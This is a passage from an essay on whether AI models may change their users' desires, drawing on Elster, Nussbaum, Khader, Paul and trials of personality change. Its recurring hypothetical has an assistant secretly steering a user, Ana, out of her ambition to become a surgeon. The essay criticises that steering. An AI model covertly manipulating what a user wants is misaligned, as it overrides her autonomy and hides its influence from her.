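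Ana's ambition may be conditional on how she loses it. She might be happy to give up surgery if she tried it and disliked it, but not if an assistant had quietly talked her out of it. Her old wish would then stop counting if experience changed her mind, but would still count if the assistant did. The assistant could find this out by asking her, but asking would reveal that it was steering her.

### Standards that do not depend on what people want

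Hedonism seems to offer a fixed standard, which is how much pleasure and pain each life would contain. If the assistant is right that Ana would be happier wanting less, then on this view the steering benefits her, whatever she wants now. But people sometimes reject this standard for themselves. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think clearly in torment than be comfortable but confused. Ana may likewise prefer a hard life spent trying to become a surgeon to a pleasant one spent doing something else.

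Hedonism also depends more on a person's likes and dislikes than it seems to. On Parfit's account, a sensation is painful because the person dislikes it. He points to drugs that leave the sensation unchanged but stop patients from minding it, which we regard as effective painkillers. An AI that changed which experiences Ana liked could therefore make her life more pleasant without changing anything else in it. The care home managers could do the same by getting the residents to enjoy the bad food.

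An objective list is harder to manipulate. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities and the awareness of true beauty, and his examples of bad things include being deceived and manipulated. If deception and manipulation belong on the list, the secret steering harms Ana even if she ends up content, although the benefits might outweigh the harm. The list also gives a reason to worry about Leila if her circumstances narrowed her desires, because an education could be good for her even though she doesn't want one.

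Perfectionism, which Heathwood groups with the objective list theories, holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person develops and uses the capacities central to human nature. On this view, Ana might gain from years of surgical training even if she never qualified, or from a quieter life spent learning the cello and bringing up children. Her chance of becoming a surgeon is weak evidence about which life would develop her more, so the assistant's prediction would be much less useful than it is under hedonism.

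Objective list theories give a fixed standard, but they can overrule the person. Parfit borrows an example from John Rawls of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, even though he knows he could do important work in mathematics. On an objective list, he would probably be better off as a mathematician, and an AI that acted on this would be changing a harmless man's desires to suit somebody else's idea of a good life. Desire-based theories have problems too. They imply, for example, that if a man most wanted to hurt people without being caught, a life spent doing so would be the best one for him.

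Parfit ends with a possible compromise that he does not fully endorse. He suggests that it may be good for people to have things such as knowledge, love and rational activity while strongly wanting them, and that either part has little or no value without the other. If so, an assistant would do Ana little or no good just by making her want whatever was easiest to get, or by pushing her into a worthwhile life that she did not want. It might still succeed in giving her a worthwhile life that she loved, but she could object to how it had done so.

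## Deciding whether present desires deserve deference

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. If we judge by his desires, he has lost nothing. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) called this an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what is available. In the title chapter, he asks why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants have already shrunk to fit what it offers. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because he expected to go without them, so his indifference can hardly justify keeping them from him.

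A developer who builds an assistant to serve people's present desires faces the same problem, since some users will have stopped wanting things they should have had. But almost everyone has adjusted their desires to their circumstances in some way, so an assistant that stopped deferring whenever it suspected adaptation could overrule nearly anyone.

### Adaptation behind a person's back

Elster objects to only some adjustments of desire. He contrasts the fox with people who engage in character planning, who know the limits of their situation and deliberately shape their desires to fit them. Richard Holton, in a preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, gives the example of Stoics and Buddhists, who have a second-order desire for desires that suit the world as it is. The fox has no such desire, and his wants change through a process he neither chose nor noticed. LibreTexts' *The capability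 approach and adaptive preferences* describes this process as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that the fox's case is worse but thinks Elster never properly explained why. The reason can't be just that the process is unconscious, because people become hungry and sleepy without planning to, and nobody thinks this threatens their autonomy. For Colburn, autonomy means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision.

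Colburn's own answer is that adaptation is a covert influence, meaning one that could not explain the person's preference once they knew about it. The fox cannot keep believing that the grapes are sour once he realises that his only reason for thinking so is that he can't reach them. Colburn borrows another example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. The audience come out wanting ice cream and suppose that they just like it. If someone tells them about the frames, they may find their own reasons for wanting it or see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Until they know about the frames, they are not really deciding for themselves.

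Deliberately shaping one's own desires can be troubling too. Colburn mentions David Zimmerman's worry about people who get rid of desires on purpose because their options are so poor. A prisoner might train himself to stop wanting to see his children, knowing what he was doing and why, but it would still be better to let him see them.

### Contentment among deprived people

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, argues that people who live with lasting hardship may limit their desires to what seems feasible, which spares them disappointment. Their deprivation then hardly shows up in measures of happiness or satisfied desire. But someone who is underfed and overworked is badly off even if they score well on such measures.

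Sen's best-known example comes from a survey whose figures Nussbaum reports in *Women and Human Development*. In 1944, a year after the Bengal famine, a public health institute asked people living near Calcutta about their health. Among widowers, 45.6% described it as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of widows. No widows chose "indifferent", the more subjective answer. Yet widows in India tended to be particularly short of food and health care.

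It is hard to tell how much of this gap comes from widows expecting little. Nussbaum notes that privileged people can err in the other direction, since a man used to being looked after may feel unusually discontented when he loses the person who looked after him. Some widows may also have thought it unwise to complain to an official. Still, the gap is very large and is the opposite of what we would expect from what we know about widows' health.

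Nussbaum adds cases from her own visits to India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She did not protest, because she thought this was how things were and would remain. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She hated the beatings but regarded them as something women had to put up with, and only later came to think he was violating her rights. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met women who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme reached their village, they apparently did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy.

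The programme made these women less contented, and they began asking the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum counts this as progress, and it is hard to disagree. The case shows that changing what people want can be good for them even when it leaves them less satisfied.

Low expectations can make deprivation worse as well as hide it. In Sen's account of bargaining within families, a person who values her own well-being less tends to get a smaller share of what the family has. If she then accepts the smaller share as fair, nobody has much reason to change it. Sen warns against taking the absence of protest as evidence that there is no inequality.

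### Which adaptations are suspect

As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Most people drop such ambitions, without planning to, when they see that they can't achieve them. This looks a lot like the fox's change of mind about the grapes he couldn't reach, but people are usually better off for it. Nussbaum concludes that Elster's account condemns too much. To explain why it is worse for a peasant to stop hoping for political equality than for a short man to stop hoping to play professional basketball, we need some account of what people are entitled to.

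Richard Brandt hoped to identify defective desires without relying on a view about what is worth wanting. He proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly considers the relevant facts, with nobody praising, blaming or pressing them. One of his examples is a wealthy man who grew up poor in the Depression and still eats stale bread and buys second-hand clothes, to his family's distress. Brandt thought that such an exaggerated desire to save would weaken once the man understood where it came from. Nussbaum replies that we cannot call a desire for money exaggerated without a view about how much money should matter. An AI company that claimed to have a neutral method of detecting defective desires would face the same objection.

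The philosopher Serene Khader accepts that a value judgment is needed and tries to keep it modest. On her definition, a preference is adaptive in the worrying sense if it meets three conditions:

- It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
- It formed in conditions that were bad for basic flourishing.
- We have reason to think the person would change it if they examined it and lived in better conditions.

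The opera singer's lost ambition fails the first condition, because people can flourish without singing professionally. The women in Andhra Pradesh seem to have met all three. The third condition makes the diagnosis a prediction about the person, which somebody can test by talking to her and improving her circumstances.

Khader also warns that a preference that looks adaptive may be a sensible trade-off. Suppose a woman gives her husband the best food because she depends on his goodwill. She may know that she needs more to eat. In that case, she already values her health but lacks a safe way to act on it, so persuading her to value it would be pointless.

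### Objections to discounting adaptive preferences

Donald Bruckner defends many preferences that other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes. In his view, coming to want what one can have is often not irrational. He would judge whether an adaptive preference is good or bad by how the person who has it appraises it. This test respects people more than letting an outside expert decide, and it would protect someone who moved to a small town for work, came to love it and is glad that she did.

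But people's appraisals of their desires can adapt too. Colburn discusses an example of Marilyn Friedman's in which a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband strongly wants not to wash the dishes, and just as strongly wants not to have such disobedient desires. If we go by her own appraisal, her wish not to wash the dishes is the one that should change. Most of us would be more suspicious of her wish to be obedient.

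Elizabeth Barnes raises a different problem. Many disabled people say that their lives go well and that they would not choose to be otherwise, and others often attribute this to adaptation. Barnes points out that we would find the preference suspect only if we already believed that being disabled made life worse. Calling the preference adaptive therefore can't show that disability is bad. But it gives people who seldom listened to disabled people an excuse to ignore them.

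The case of the Bengal widows withstands this objection fairly well, because there was evidence about the widows' food and health that did not depend on doubting their word. An assistant often has no comparable evidence. It may know only what a user has typed and some generalisations about people like her.

Rosa Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person when judged from one point in their life and unobjectionable when judged from another. For example, a girl might be able to become either a scholar or a weaver, but live in a place that lets girls only weave. It might have been better for her, as a girl, to develop the scholar's desires. But by 40 she may have spent decades mastering her craft, and weaving may now do more for her than a university course would. Her childhood gives us a reason to open schools to girls, but it does not follow that we should try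 to turn the weaver into a scholar.

Dale Dorsey goes further, arguing that adaptation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a preference to lose its authority. Tom's craving for cigarettes did not come from a lack of options, yet he has good reason to be rid of it. The amateur who gave up on opera did adapt, and nothing is wrong with what she wants now. When an adaptive preference does seem suspect, something other than the adaptation explains why.

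Dorsey seems right that the label alone doesn't settle whether a desire deserves deference, but it may still be a useful warning. If a person's surroundings ruled something out, she is more likely to lack information about it, or to have been afraid to say she wanted it. Nussbaum notes that women living under oppression often say one thing in front of those with power over them and something quite different to people they trust. An assistant could look for both problems.

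### Leila's indifference

Leila, who grew up where girls could not study, says she never wanted to. If this is true, she is not quite like the fox, who wanted the grapes before he gave up on them. Sen's cases fit her better, because they include people who have gone without something all their lives and are used to it. Her indifference is also harder to test for this reason. Elster expected adaptive preferences to reverse fairly easily when circumstances changed, as when someone prefers the city while living there and the country after moving, but a lifelong habit of not considering something may persist long after the obstacle has gone.

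On Khader's definition, much depends on Leila's current life. If she cannot read and has to ask her husband for every bus fare, her lack of interest in any kind of education may well be inconsistent with her basic flourishing. Sen counts literacy as part of a person's well-being. But if she reads, earns her own money and simply doesn't want a degree, she is like millions of people who could have gone to university and didn't want to. We could then infer little from where she grew up about whether her preference is good for her.

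Nobody can observe what Leila would want if she had grown up somewhere else. So her assistant should treat her present desires as her own and follow them when helping her. Her history is still a reason to make sure she knows her options, but the assistant should not conclude that she secretly wants to study, or that she would if she were thinking properly.

### From "adaptive" to "someone may change it"

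Even if Leila's indifference is adaptive in Khader's sense, it takes a further argument to show that anyone may change it, and the literature on adaptive preferences mostly does not supply one. Nussbaum's chapter, for example, is about which preferences should count when a country chooses its basic political principles. She wants states to guarantee people certain capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do and be things, and to let each person decide whether to use them. In Leila's case, this supports opening the university to her while leaving her free to stay away.

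Nussbaum also gives a reason to care about desires we doubt. She regards people as active, striving beings, and thinks their reaching out for something has some dignity of its own. If she is right, we aren't free to reshape a desire just because we doubt it.

An assistant could respond to Leila in several ways, without knowing whether her indifference is adaptive:

| What the assistant does | If a lack of options made her indifferent | If she would have felt the same anywhere |
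|---|---|---|
| Leaves the subject alone | She may miss something she would have valued | She loses nothing |
| Tells her about courses, fees and admissions | She may find that she is interested | She loses a few minutes |
| Helps her find a grant or childcare | Studying becomes a real possibility, and interest may follow | She has an option that she doesn't use |
| Asks what she would want if nobody objected | She may voice a wish she had kept quiet | She says no |
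| Secretly makes her want to study | She may get an education, through another influence she did not choose | She loses a preference that was her own |

The three middle responses do some good if the suspicion is correct and little harm if it is mistaken. They also help the assistant find out whether it is correct. Secretly changing Leila's desire has neither advantage, because her new enthusiasm would look the same whether the change had uncovered a buried wish or created one.

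Some evidence suggests that people's view of themselves changes when their options do. Sen cites Zarina Bhatty's study of women in Allahabad who earned money making beedis, a kind of cheap cigarette. Most had more money to spend and more say in spending it, and most said their families treated them better because of what they earned. Many felt that women should have an independent income. The lace makers Maria Mies studied in Narsapur gained much less. They worked at home and saw this as a spare-time supplement to their husbands' jobs, even though traders sold the lace on the world market. These are observations of particular groups, not experiments, but they suggest that an opportunity may help a person more if she can recognise it as her own achievement.

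Examples can help too. Nussbaum quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable seller who made films with SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women. Datania found that poor women who saw others like themselves employed as health workers concluded that they could learn the job too. Leila's assistant could tell her about women from her region who went to university. It would have to include some who regretted it and stop if she wasn't interested, because telling her a story every day about a happy graduate would be a campaign to persuade her.

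Even an open conversation can hurt someone if it leaves her with no new options. Nussbaum begins her chapter with a passage from Rabindranath Tagore, in which a wife says that total neglect may be less painful than resenting an injustice one cannot change. Nussbaum still thinks it is progress when people realise that they have a right to better treatment, even if they cannot get it yet. This view is easier to accept in the case of the women in Andhra Pradesh, who could go to the local government together, than in the case of a woman alone with her phone, whose husband reads her messages. The assistant should find out whether it is safe for Leila to talk about studying before encouraging her to think about it.

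### Lowering Ana's ambitions

Ana's assistant has the opposite effect to the programme in Andhra Pradesh. Because her chance of becoming a surgeon is poor, it gets her to want something easier to achieve. Her new preference for a quieter life would be an adaptive preference in the broad sense, since it exists because an option looked out of reach. The fox's mind changed his desires in the same way, but the assistant would have a weaker basis for doing so, because the fox couldn't reach the grapes, whereas Ana might still qualify.

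Elster would classify the case differently, because he separates adaptive preferences from desires that someone else induces by deliberate manipulation. But this distinction does not help the assistant. Ana's desires would change without her awareness, which is the objection to adaptive preferences, and another party would have arranged the change, which is the objection to manipulation.

Colburn's account explains the fault well. Ana would say that she had thought about the night shifts and realised surgery was not for her, but someone who had read all her conversations with the assistant would say that it had steered her. She would be in a position to decide only after reading them too. She might then find that she still preferred the quieter life for reasons of her own, or she might be furious.

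Under Khader's definition, however, Ana's new preference would probably not be worrying, since she can flourish without being a surgeon. An assistant that checked only whether people's desires were compatible with a decent life would therefore approve of what it had done to her. It would also need to check how the desire came about.

The assistant might reply that people are often better off without unrealistic ambitions, as Nussbaum accepts. That is a good reason to tell Ana her odds. She could then lower her sights, apply to more places or decide that a one-in-five chance was worth taking. She could also ask why her chances are poor, and the reason may matter a great deal. If medical schools are rejecting her because of her accent or her parents' income, making her want less would reduce her disappointment, but it would also stop her from complaining about how the schools treated her. If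 an assistant did this to thousands of applicants like Ana, the schools would have fewer of them to reject, and few people would say in a survey that they minded.

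## Getting consent to a change that cannot be foreseen in full

Tom asked for the change himself, whereas Ana's assistant never asked whether it could steer her. Adults may usually do what they like with their own tastes. But to consent to something, a person has to understand what it involves, and Tom has never been someone who loves running and doesn't want a cigarette. If the assistant succeeds, he will also judge the result by his new desires. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that many of life's biggest decisions share these two features, and that people cannot make them rationally in the way they usually try to.

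### Becoming a vampire or a parent

In *Vampires and life decisions* (Oxford University Press, 2014), Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it. They love it and say that no human could understand what it is like. Their enthusiasm is hard to interpret, because becoming vampires changed what they care about. It is unclear whether you should go by your assessment as a human or the one you would make as a vampire.

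Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could not have known without having it and also changes your core preferences. Paul thinks having a first child usually does both, whereas a first taste of Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, usually only teaches you what it tastes like.

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, sets out the argument as it applies to parenthood:

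1. To choose rationally, you give each possible outcome a value, at least roughly, multiply it by its probability, and pick the option with the highest total.
2. People deciding whether to have a child are supposed to judge mainly by what it would be like for them.
3. Nobody can know what having a first child is like before having one.
4. Without knowing what it is like, you cannot tell even roughly how good or bad it would be for you.
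5. So you cannot rationally choose to have a child on this basis, and you cannot rationally choose to remain childless on it either.

Paul compares prospective parents to Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned all the science of colour. When she first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Beforehand, she cannot know whether she will find it joyful or frightening, or how strongly she will feel. Paul thinks people learn equally little about having a child of their own from babysitting a niece.

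Suppose a woman assigns a value of 50 to remaining childless, and thinks she has a 70% chance of loving motherhood and a 30% chance of hating it. If loving it would be worth 80 to her and hating it would be worth 20, having a child has an expected value of 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62, so she should have one. If the values are 60 and 10, the expected value is 45 and she shouldn't. On Paul's view, she has no grounds for choosing either pair of values. Decision theorists have rules for people who don't know the probabilities, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but she would need values to apply those rules too.

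She could ignore her own feelings and go by statistics. The studies Paul cites are mixed, but many suggest that parents with children at home are less satisfied with their lives on average. Paul imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one purely because of the averages. Paul finds this bizarre, since Sally's own feelings would play no part in one of the most personal decisions of her life.

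Paul's solution is to choose based on whether you want to discover who you would become, rather than on what you expect life as a parent or a vampire to be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* raises two problems with this. Curiosity seems a poor reason to create a child, who has interests too, and it doesn't help someone choose between two options that would both transform them.

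The proposal might suit Leila, who could take a short course out of curiosity without deciding that she wants a degree. It suits Tom badly, because he wants to stop smoking and would be pleased if the result held no surprises. A company could also sell almost any change by inviting people to "discover who you'll become".

### Big decisions and small steps

*Big Decisions* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2006) had already suggested that ordinary decision theory suits medium-sized decisions and may fail for very small and very big ones. Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become the "boring type" that his friends had become. He eventually had a child, became just as boring and was happy. She asks who can say whether he chose correctly, since he disapproved of his future personality beforehand and approved of it afterwards.

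In her view, big decisions are irreversible and change the beliefs and desires that people reason from. Without stable preferences to decide by, a person can only make a leap. She suggests that people can still act reasonably by making the leap smaller, as couples do when they live together before marrying.

This is useful advice for an AI, which could work on Tom's habits over several months and let him stop at any point. But small steps do not remove the problem, because by the third month Tom will already have changed somewhat when he decides whether to continue. A person might accept each step towards a change that they would have refused as a whole at the start.

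### What other people can tell you

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that parenthood is so mysterious. She had sometimes felt like a parent to her sister, who is seven years younger, and had watched a close friend raise a baby. When she had her own child, loving it felt much as she had imagined. Harman points out that not knowing which experience you will have is different from not knowing what each would be like. A woman can't be sure whether she will have postnatal depression, but if she has been depressed before, she knows a good deal about what it would be like.

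Paul replies that, in that case, parenthood was not transformative for Harman, because she had already had the relevant experience. This protects the definition, but it also means that to tell whether a change will be transformative, we have to know what the person has already lived through as well as what kind of change it is.

Harman also argues that people can learn the value of an experience they cannot imagine. Suppose everyone who opens a certain box reports an amazing experience they could never have anticipated, and seems to lead a more fulfilling life afterwards. You could rationally open the box without any idea what was in it. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, add that a new experience often resembles familiar ones closely enough for people to estimate how much they would like it.

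Paul objects that someone who relies on other people's reports is no longer choosing by what the experience would be like for them, so the choice is not authentically theirs. But people often rely on such reports. A patient who has never had a hip replacement may ask people who have had one how it went, and we don't think the decision is any less hers.

A more serious difficulty is that people may be glad of a change that was bad for them. Harman imagines a 14-year-old who sees how much her friends love their babies and concludes that she should have one, because she would be glad of it too. She probably would be, but her love for the child would make it reasonable to be glad even if having a baby at 14 had made her life worse. Harman's remedy is to ask people why they are glad. If a former smoker says he breathes more easily and has more money, Tom learns something about the benefits of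 quitting. But if the man says only that he can't imagine being anyone else, Tom mostly learns that the man is attached to the person he has become.

Statistics need similar care. Suppose that half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that a woman who might decline an epidural doesn't know that she has a 50% chance of a miraculous experience. Likewise, Tom may learn little from an average success rate if he has smoked for 40 years and most of the people studied had smoked for five.

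Richard Pettigrew proposes collecting data on how people's preferences change and how they value the outcome. Paul objects that this treats our future selves like third parties. That may be a fair criticism of a theory of rational choice, but someone deciding whether to agree to a change would still want the data.

### Becoming someone by choosing

In *Transformative Choices* (2015), Chang thinks that Paul gives too much weight to how experiences feel. In 1999, an operation partly restored the sight of Mike May, who had been blind for 43 years. Even if he could not know beforehand what seeing would feel like, he could expect to depend less on other people, so he could roughly estimate the operation's value. When a choice may change your preferences, Chang's default is to decide by your present ones, after learning what you can about those you are likely to have later.

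Chang is more interested in choices that change people as they make them. Sometimes neither of two options is better, yet they aren't equally good. Chang calls such options "on a par". A person can then commit to one of them, and the commitment creates a new reason for choosing it. A Hollywood plastic surgeon who decides to give up her wealth and volunteer in a war zone may change who she is by deciding, before she has treated anyone there. But committing to a clearly worse option can't by itself make it the right one.

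If Chang is right, an AI can help people compare their options but cannot make the commitment for them. Surgery and a quieter life may well be on a par for Ana, in which case she could have made either one her own by choosing it. Her assistant took that opportunity from her, even if the life it picked was no worse than the other.

### Consent to psychedelic therapy

These replies make a good case that people can rationally choose changes they cannot fully imagine, but they do not establish how much a person must understand before someone else may bring the change about. Doctors face this question in psychedelic therapy, which combines psychotherapy with a drug such as LSD or psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms. During a session, patients may feel that the boundary between themselves and the world has dissolved, and some have different values, beliefs or personality traits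 afterwards. *Ethical issues with psychedelic-assisted treatments in psychiatry* (2025), a review of the literature, lists many authors who think such unpredictable effects complicate informed consent.

Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, distinguishes two functions of informed consent. Consent authorises the doctor to do something that would otherwise wrong the patient, and it helps the patient choose a treatment that fits their values. Jacobs thinks that better information may be enough for authorisation, but that patients still cannot judge whether the therapy fits their values, because they cannot grasp the experience beforehand and don't know which values they will have afterwards.

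The bioethicists Smith and Sisti are more optimistic. They propose an enhanced consent process in which patients would learn that they may feel they have lost themselves, and that they may become more outgoing and open to new ideas. Patients would also hear about rare risks to mental health and the possibility that the therapist will touch them. Smith and Sisti admit that nobody can fully convey what a mystical experience is like. But they point out that we accept people's consent to marriage, new jobs and ordinary psychotherapy, which people cannot fully imagine in advance either.

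*Giving Consent to the Ineffable* (Villiger, 2024) argues that psychedelic therapy is not much like a relationship, ordinary psychotherapy or a new job. Relationships and psychotherapy change people gradually, so they can reconsider along the way, and someone who dislikes a new job can leave it. A single psychedelic session can change a person in ways that are hard to reverse, and the drug may make them more suggestible for some time afterwards. Villiger still thinks patients can often consent, because they know that they want to escape their present condition and that the therapy is an effective way to do so.

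This is a good argument for a severely depressed patient for whom other treatments have failed, provided the therapy works. When Villiger wrote, most of the results came from small early trials. The argument also covers only the change the patient is seeking. Someone desperate to lose their depression may not want a new religious outlook.

Cheung and colleagues want psychedelics to meet the same ethical standards as other medicine. Jacobs (2025), in *Excusing Psychedelics and Accommodating Psychedelics*, agrees about the standards but replies that doctors may have to meet them differently. The European Psychiatric Association's policy paper, *Use of psychedelic treatments in psychiatric clinical practice* (2025), calls for specific, enhanced consent. *Ritual to relief* (2025) recommends teaching patients beforehand that the treatment may alter their values and beliefs. The main disagreement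 is over whether such disclosure is enough.

### What Tom should know beforehand

As Jacobs explains, patients need to understand what is material to their decision about a treatment, which includes a risk of infertility but not the gauge of a needle. When a treatment changes patients' desires, telling them beforehand is especially important, because afterwards they may no longer mind what they would once have objected to.

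| What Tom should know | What the assistant could truthfully tell him |
|---|---|
| The likely direction of the change | It will try to make smoking less attractive and running more so. He may also come to enjoy evenings with friends who smoke less than he does now. |
| Its size | It can't predict how far his desires will change. The craving may weaken without disappearing, and he may never enjoy running. |
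| Whether he can reverse it | He can stop whenever he likes, but stopping may not bring back his old tastes. |
| How others judged it | It can report what former smokers say, including any who relapsed or had regrets, and how closely they resemble him. There is little evidence on whether an AI can change what people want for their own lives. |
| Who gains | His health will benefit if he stops smoking. The company may keep him as a subscriber, and the assistant should name any insurer, employer or maker of running shoes that pays for the programme. |

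The wording of a request for consent matters as well as the facts. Jacobs notes that a person may consent to a treatment under one description and refuse it under another. Tom might agree if the assistant offered to "build healthier associations", but refuse if it told him it would try to make the smell of cigarettes disgust him, including on his wife's coat. If both descriptions are accurate, the assistant should give him the second.

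Even with these gaps, Tom can probably give valid consent. He knows his craving well and wants to be rid of it, so Villiger's argument applies to him, and he is unlikely to find life without cigarettes as alien as a vampire's. But he has agreed only to this change. If the assistant later decides that caring less about his friends would help him smoke less, it has to ask him again.

### Why terms of service are not enough

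An assistant that changes a person's desires should meet the standard of consent used in medicine. People can sometimes give valid consent while knowing very little. In one of Jacobs's examples, someone orders champagne in a club without asking the price and still has to pay for it. By that standard, a company might argue that Tom consented when he signed up, because its terms said that the assistant could influence his attitudes and goals. The standard in medicine is higher because patients are giving up important protections and doctors know far more than they do. Both reasons apply to Tom. He is letting the assistant change what he cares about, and he knows only what its developer tells him, while the developer may know how the assistant's methods have affected thousands of other users.

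General terms also could not have given Tom the information he needed. When he signed up, nobody knew he would ask for help with smoking, so the terms could not describe the likely effects on him or how similar people had judged those effects. A clause broad enough to cover his request would also cover the secret steering of Ana, who accepted the same terms. She would be astonished to learn that by accepting them she had agreed to stop wanting to be a surgeon.

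## Answering a person who asks for different desires

Tom has asked his assistant to help him stop craving cigarettes and come to enjoy running. This is probably one of the strongest cases for letting an AI change someone's desires, since he raised the idea himself and can give valid consent once he knows what to expect. Refusing would also have a downside. Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin warn in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that a system that stops people changing their preferences as they wish may trap them with preferences they do not want. But people sometimes ask for new desires for bad reasons, and they often take the request back.

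### Frankfurt's unwilling addict

In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt described an addict who hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to stay off it, and he wants to act on the second desire. If he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt thinks he can fairly say that the craving moved him against his will. A willing addict may have the same craving and be glad of it. On this view, weakening Tom's craving helps him do what he wants, but doing the same to a contented smoker would be interference.

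Wanting not to act on a craving is different from wanting not to have it. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving, to understand them better, without ever taking the drug. Tom might likewise put up with his craving if he never gave in to it. The assistant could then help him avoid the shop where he buys cigarettes without trying to change his desires, so it should ask him which kind of help he wants.

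Ashton and Franklin make a similar distinction between regretting a preference and wanting to change it. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, without wanting to stop enjoying such films in future. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on dishes made with them. An assistant could reasonably help someone come to like mushrooms, but it should not treat embarrassment about enjoying a film as a request to change their taste.

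Critics of Frankfurt, among them the philosopher Gary Watson, asked why a second-order desire should have any special authority when it is just another desire. Someone with anorexia may sincerely want to stop wanting food. Friedman's obedient wife wanted not to have disobedient desires, but her upbringing had taught her to want that. We could ask whether she also wants to have that wish, and Ashton and Franklin allow any number of such levels, but a bad upbringing can shape all of them. Frankfurt thought a person could end the series by identifying decisively with one desire. That may describe how people make up their minds, but someone with anorexia can identify just as decisively with the desire to stop wanting food.

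We probably find Tom's request persuasive partly because we already think he would be better off without cigarettes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes a related point about research on self-control, which tends to use examples such as smoking, where it is clear which choice is better. Suppose Tom instead asked an assistant to make him enjoy his 80-hour working week. He might have good reasons, and his second-order desire would be just as sincere, but a decent assistant would first ask whether he could work less.

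### Helping someone who aspires

The philosopher Agnes Callard writes about people who set out to value something they only partly grasp. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* (Wolfson, 2024) discusses one of her main examples, a student who takes a music appreciation class. The student has some sense that music is worth caring about, but she can't say exactly what she is after, because she would fully understand it only if she succeeded. Callard calls this process aspiration. She thinks the student acts on "proleptic" reasons, which are placeholders for the full appreciation she doesn't yet have.

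Tom is probably not an aspirant in this sense. Callard excludes people who join a gym hoping to love exercise if their only motive is health, because they already valued it. Tom is easier to help than the music student because he can judge the result by standards he holds now, and she can't. If an assistant praised her warmly every time she played a string quartet, she might come to enjoy quartets without hearing what other people hear in them.

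Wolfson objects that Callard portrays the student as too ignorant and as hardly wanting to listen to music at all. Real aspirants have usually experienced enough of the thing to want more of it. He cites Myles Burnyeat's reading of Aristotle, on which people fully learn that skiing is enjoyable only by skiing and coming to enjoy it. If this is right, helping an aspirant mostly means finding what already appeals to her and giving her more practice with it. The assistant could play her another recording by a pianist she liked, point out a theme when it returns, and ask what she noticed.

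The AI should also expect the person's aim to change. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, describes a personal AI advisor that keeps one model of the user as they are and another of who they want to be, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap. Lang warns that people's picture of who they want to be may be incomplete or romanticised, and that a value can lose its appeal once they know it better. An advisor that fixed the aim on the first day would rely on it when the person understood it least. *GROW* (2026) presents an AI coach that avoids this by leaving the choice of goals to students and letting them revisit their values and revise their goals along the way.

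### Trials of change that people asked for

Wishes like Tom's are common. *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* reports that an average of 60% of young adults across many countries want to change their personality. Hudson and colleagues (2018) put the figure at 85–95% when researchers use standard rating scales. Personality traits are not the same as desires, but they overlap. For example, becoming more extraverted partly means wanting more company.

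*Volitional personality trait change* (Hudson and Fraley, 2015) reports two 16-week experiments on the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness). People who wanted more of a trait at the start tended to rate themselves higher on it over the following weeks and to report more of the matching behaviour. The experiments also tested two kinds of help, assigned at random. Teaching people to make specific if-then plans, such as "if I see a colleague at lunch, I will sit with them", helped, but the other kind did not.

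The British Psychological Society pointed out that nobody asked the participants' friends whether the participants had changed, and that it was unclear how long the changes would last or whether the wish to change had caused them. Hudson and colleagues later found that people's traits changed more if they carried out the new behaviour they had planned.

The 2021 trial by Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, was larger and did ask friends, relatives and partners. Its 1,523 participants each chose a trait to change and used a coaching app called PEACH for three months. The app's chatbot, which predated today's language models, talked to them twice a day, setting tasks and giving feedback. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality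 change?* reports that the most popular goals were to have fewer negative emotions (26.7%), be more conscientious (26.1%) and be more extraverted (24.6%).

| Goal | Change in own ratings | Change in other people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| More of a trait | 0.52 standard deviations | 0.35 standard deviations |
| Less of a trait | −0.58 standard deviations | −0.22 standard deviations (could be chance) |

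A rise of 0.52 standard deviations would take an average person past about 70% of people, which is a large change for three months. The ratings by friends and family matter most, because someone who has spent three months trying to become more outgoing has a reason to report success. Friends and family may have missed some of the reductions, because many participants wanted fewer negative emotions, which are easier to hide than a lack of sociability.

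The changes were still there three months after the coaching ended. But the control group waited only one month before starting the app, so the randomised comparison covers only the first month and cannot show how much of the later change would have happened anyway.

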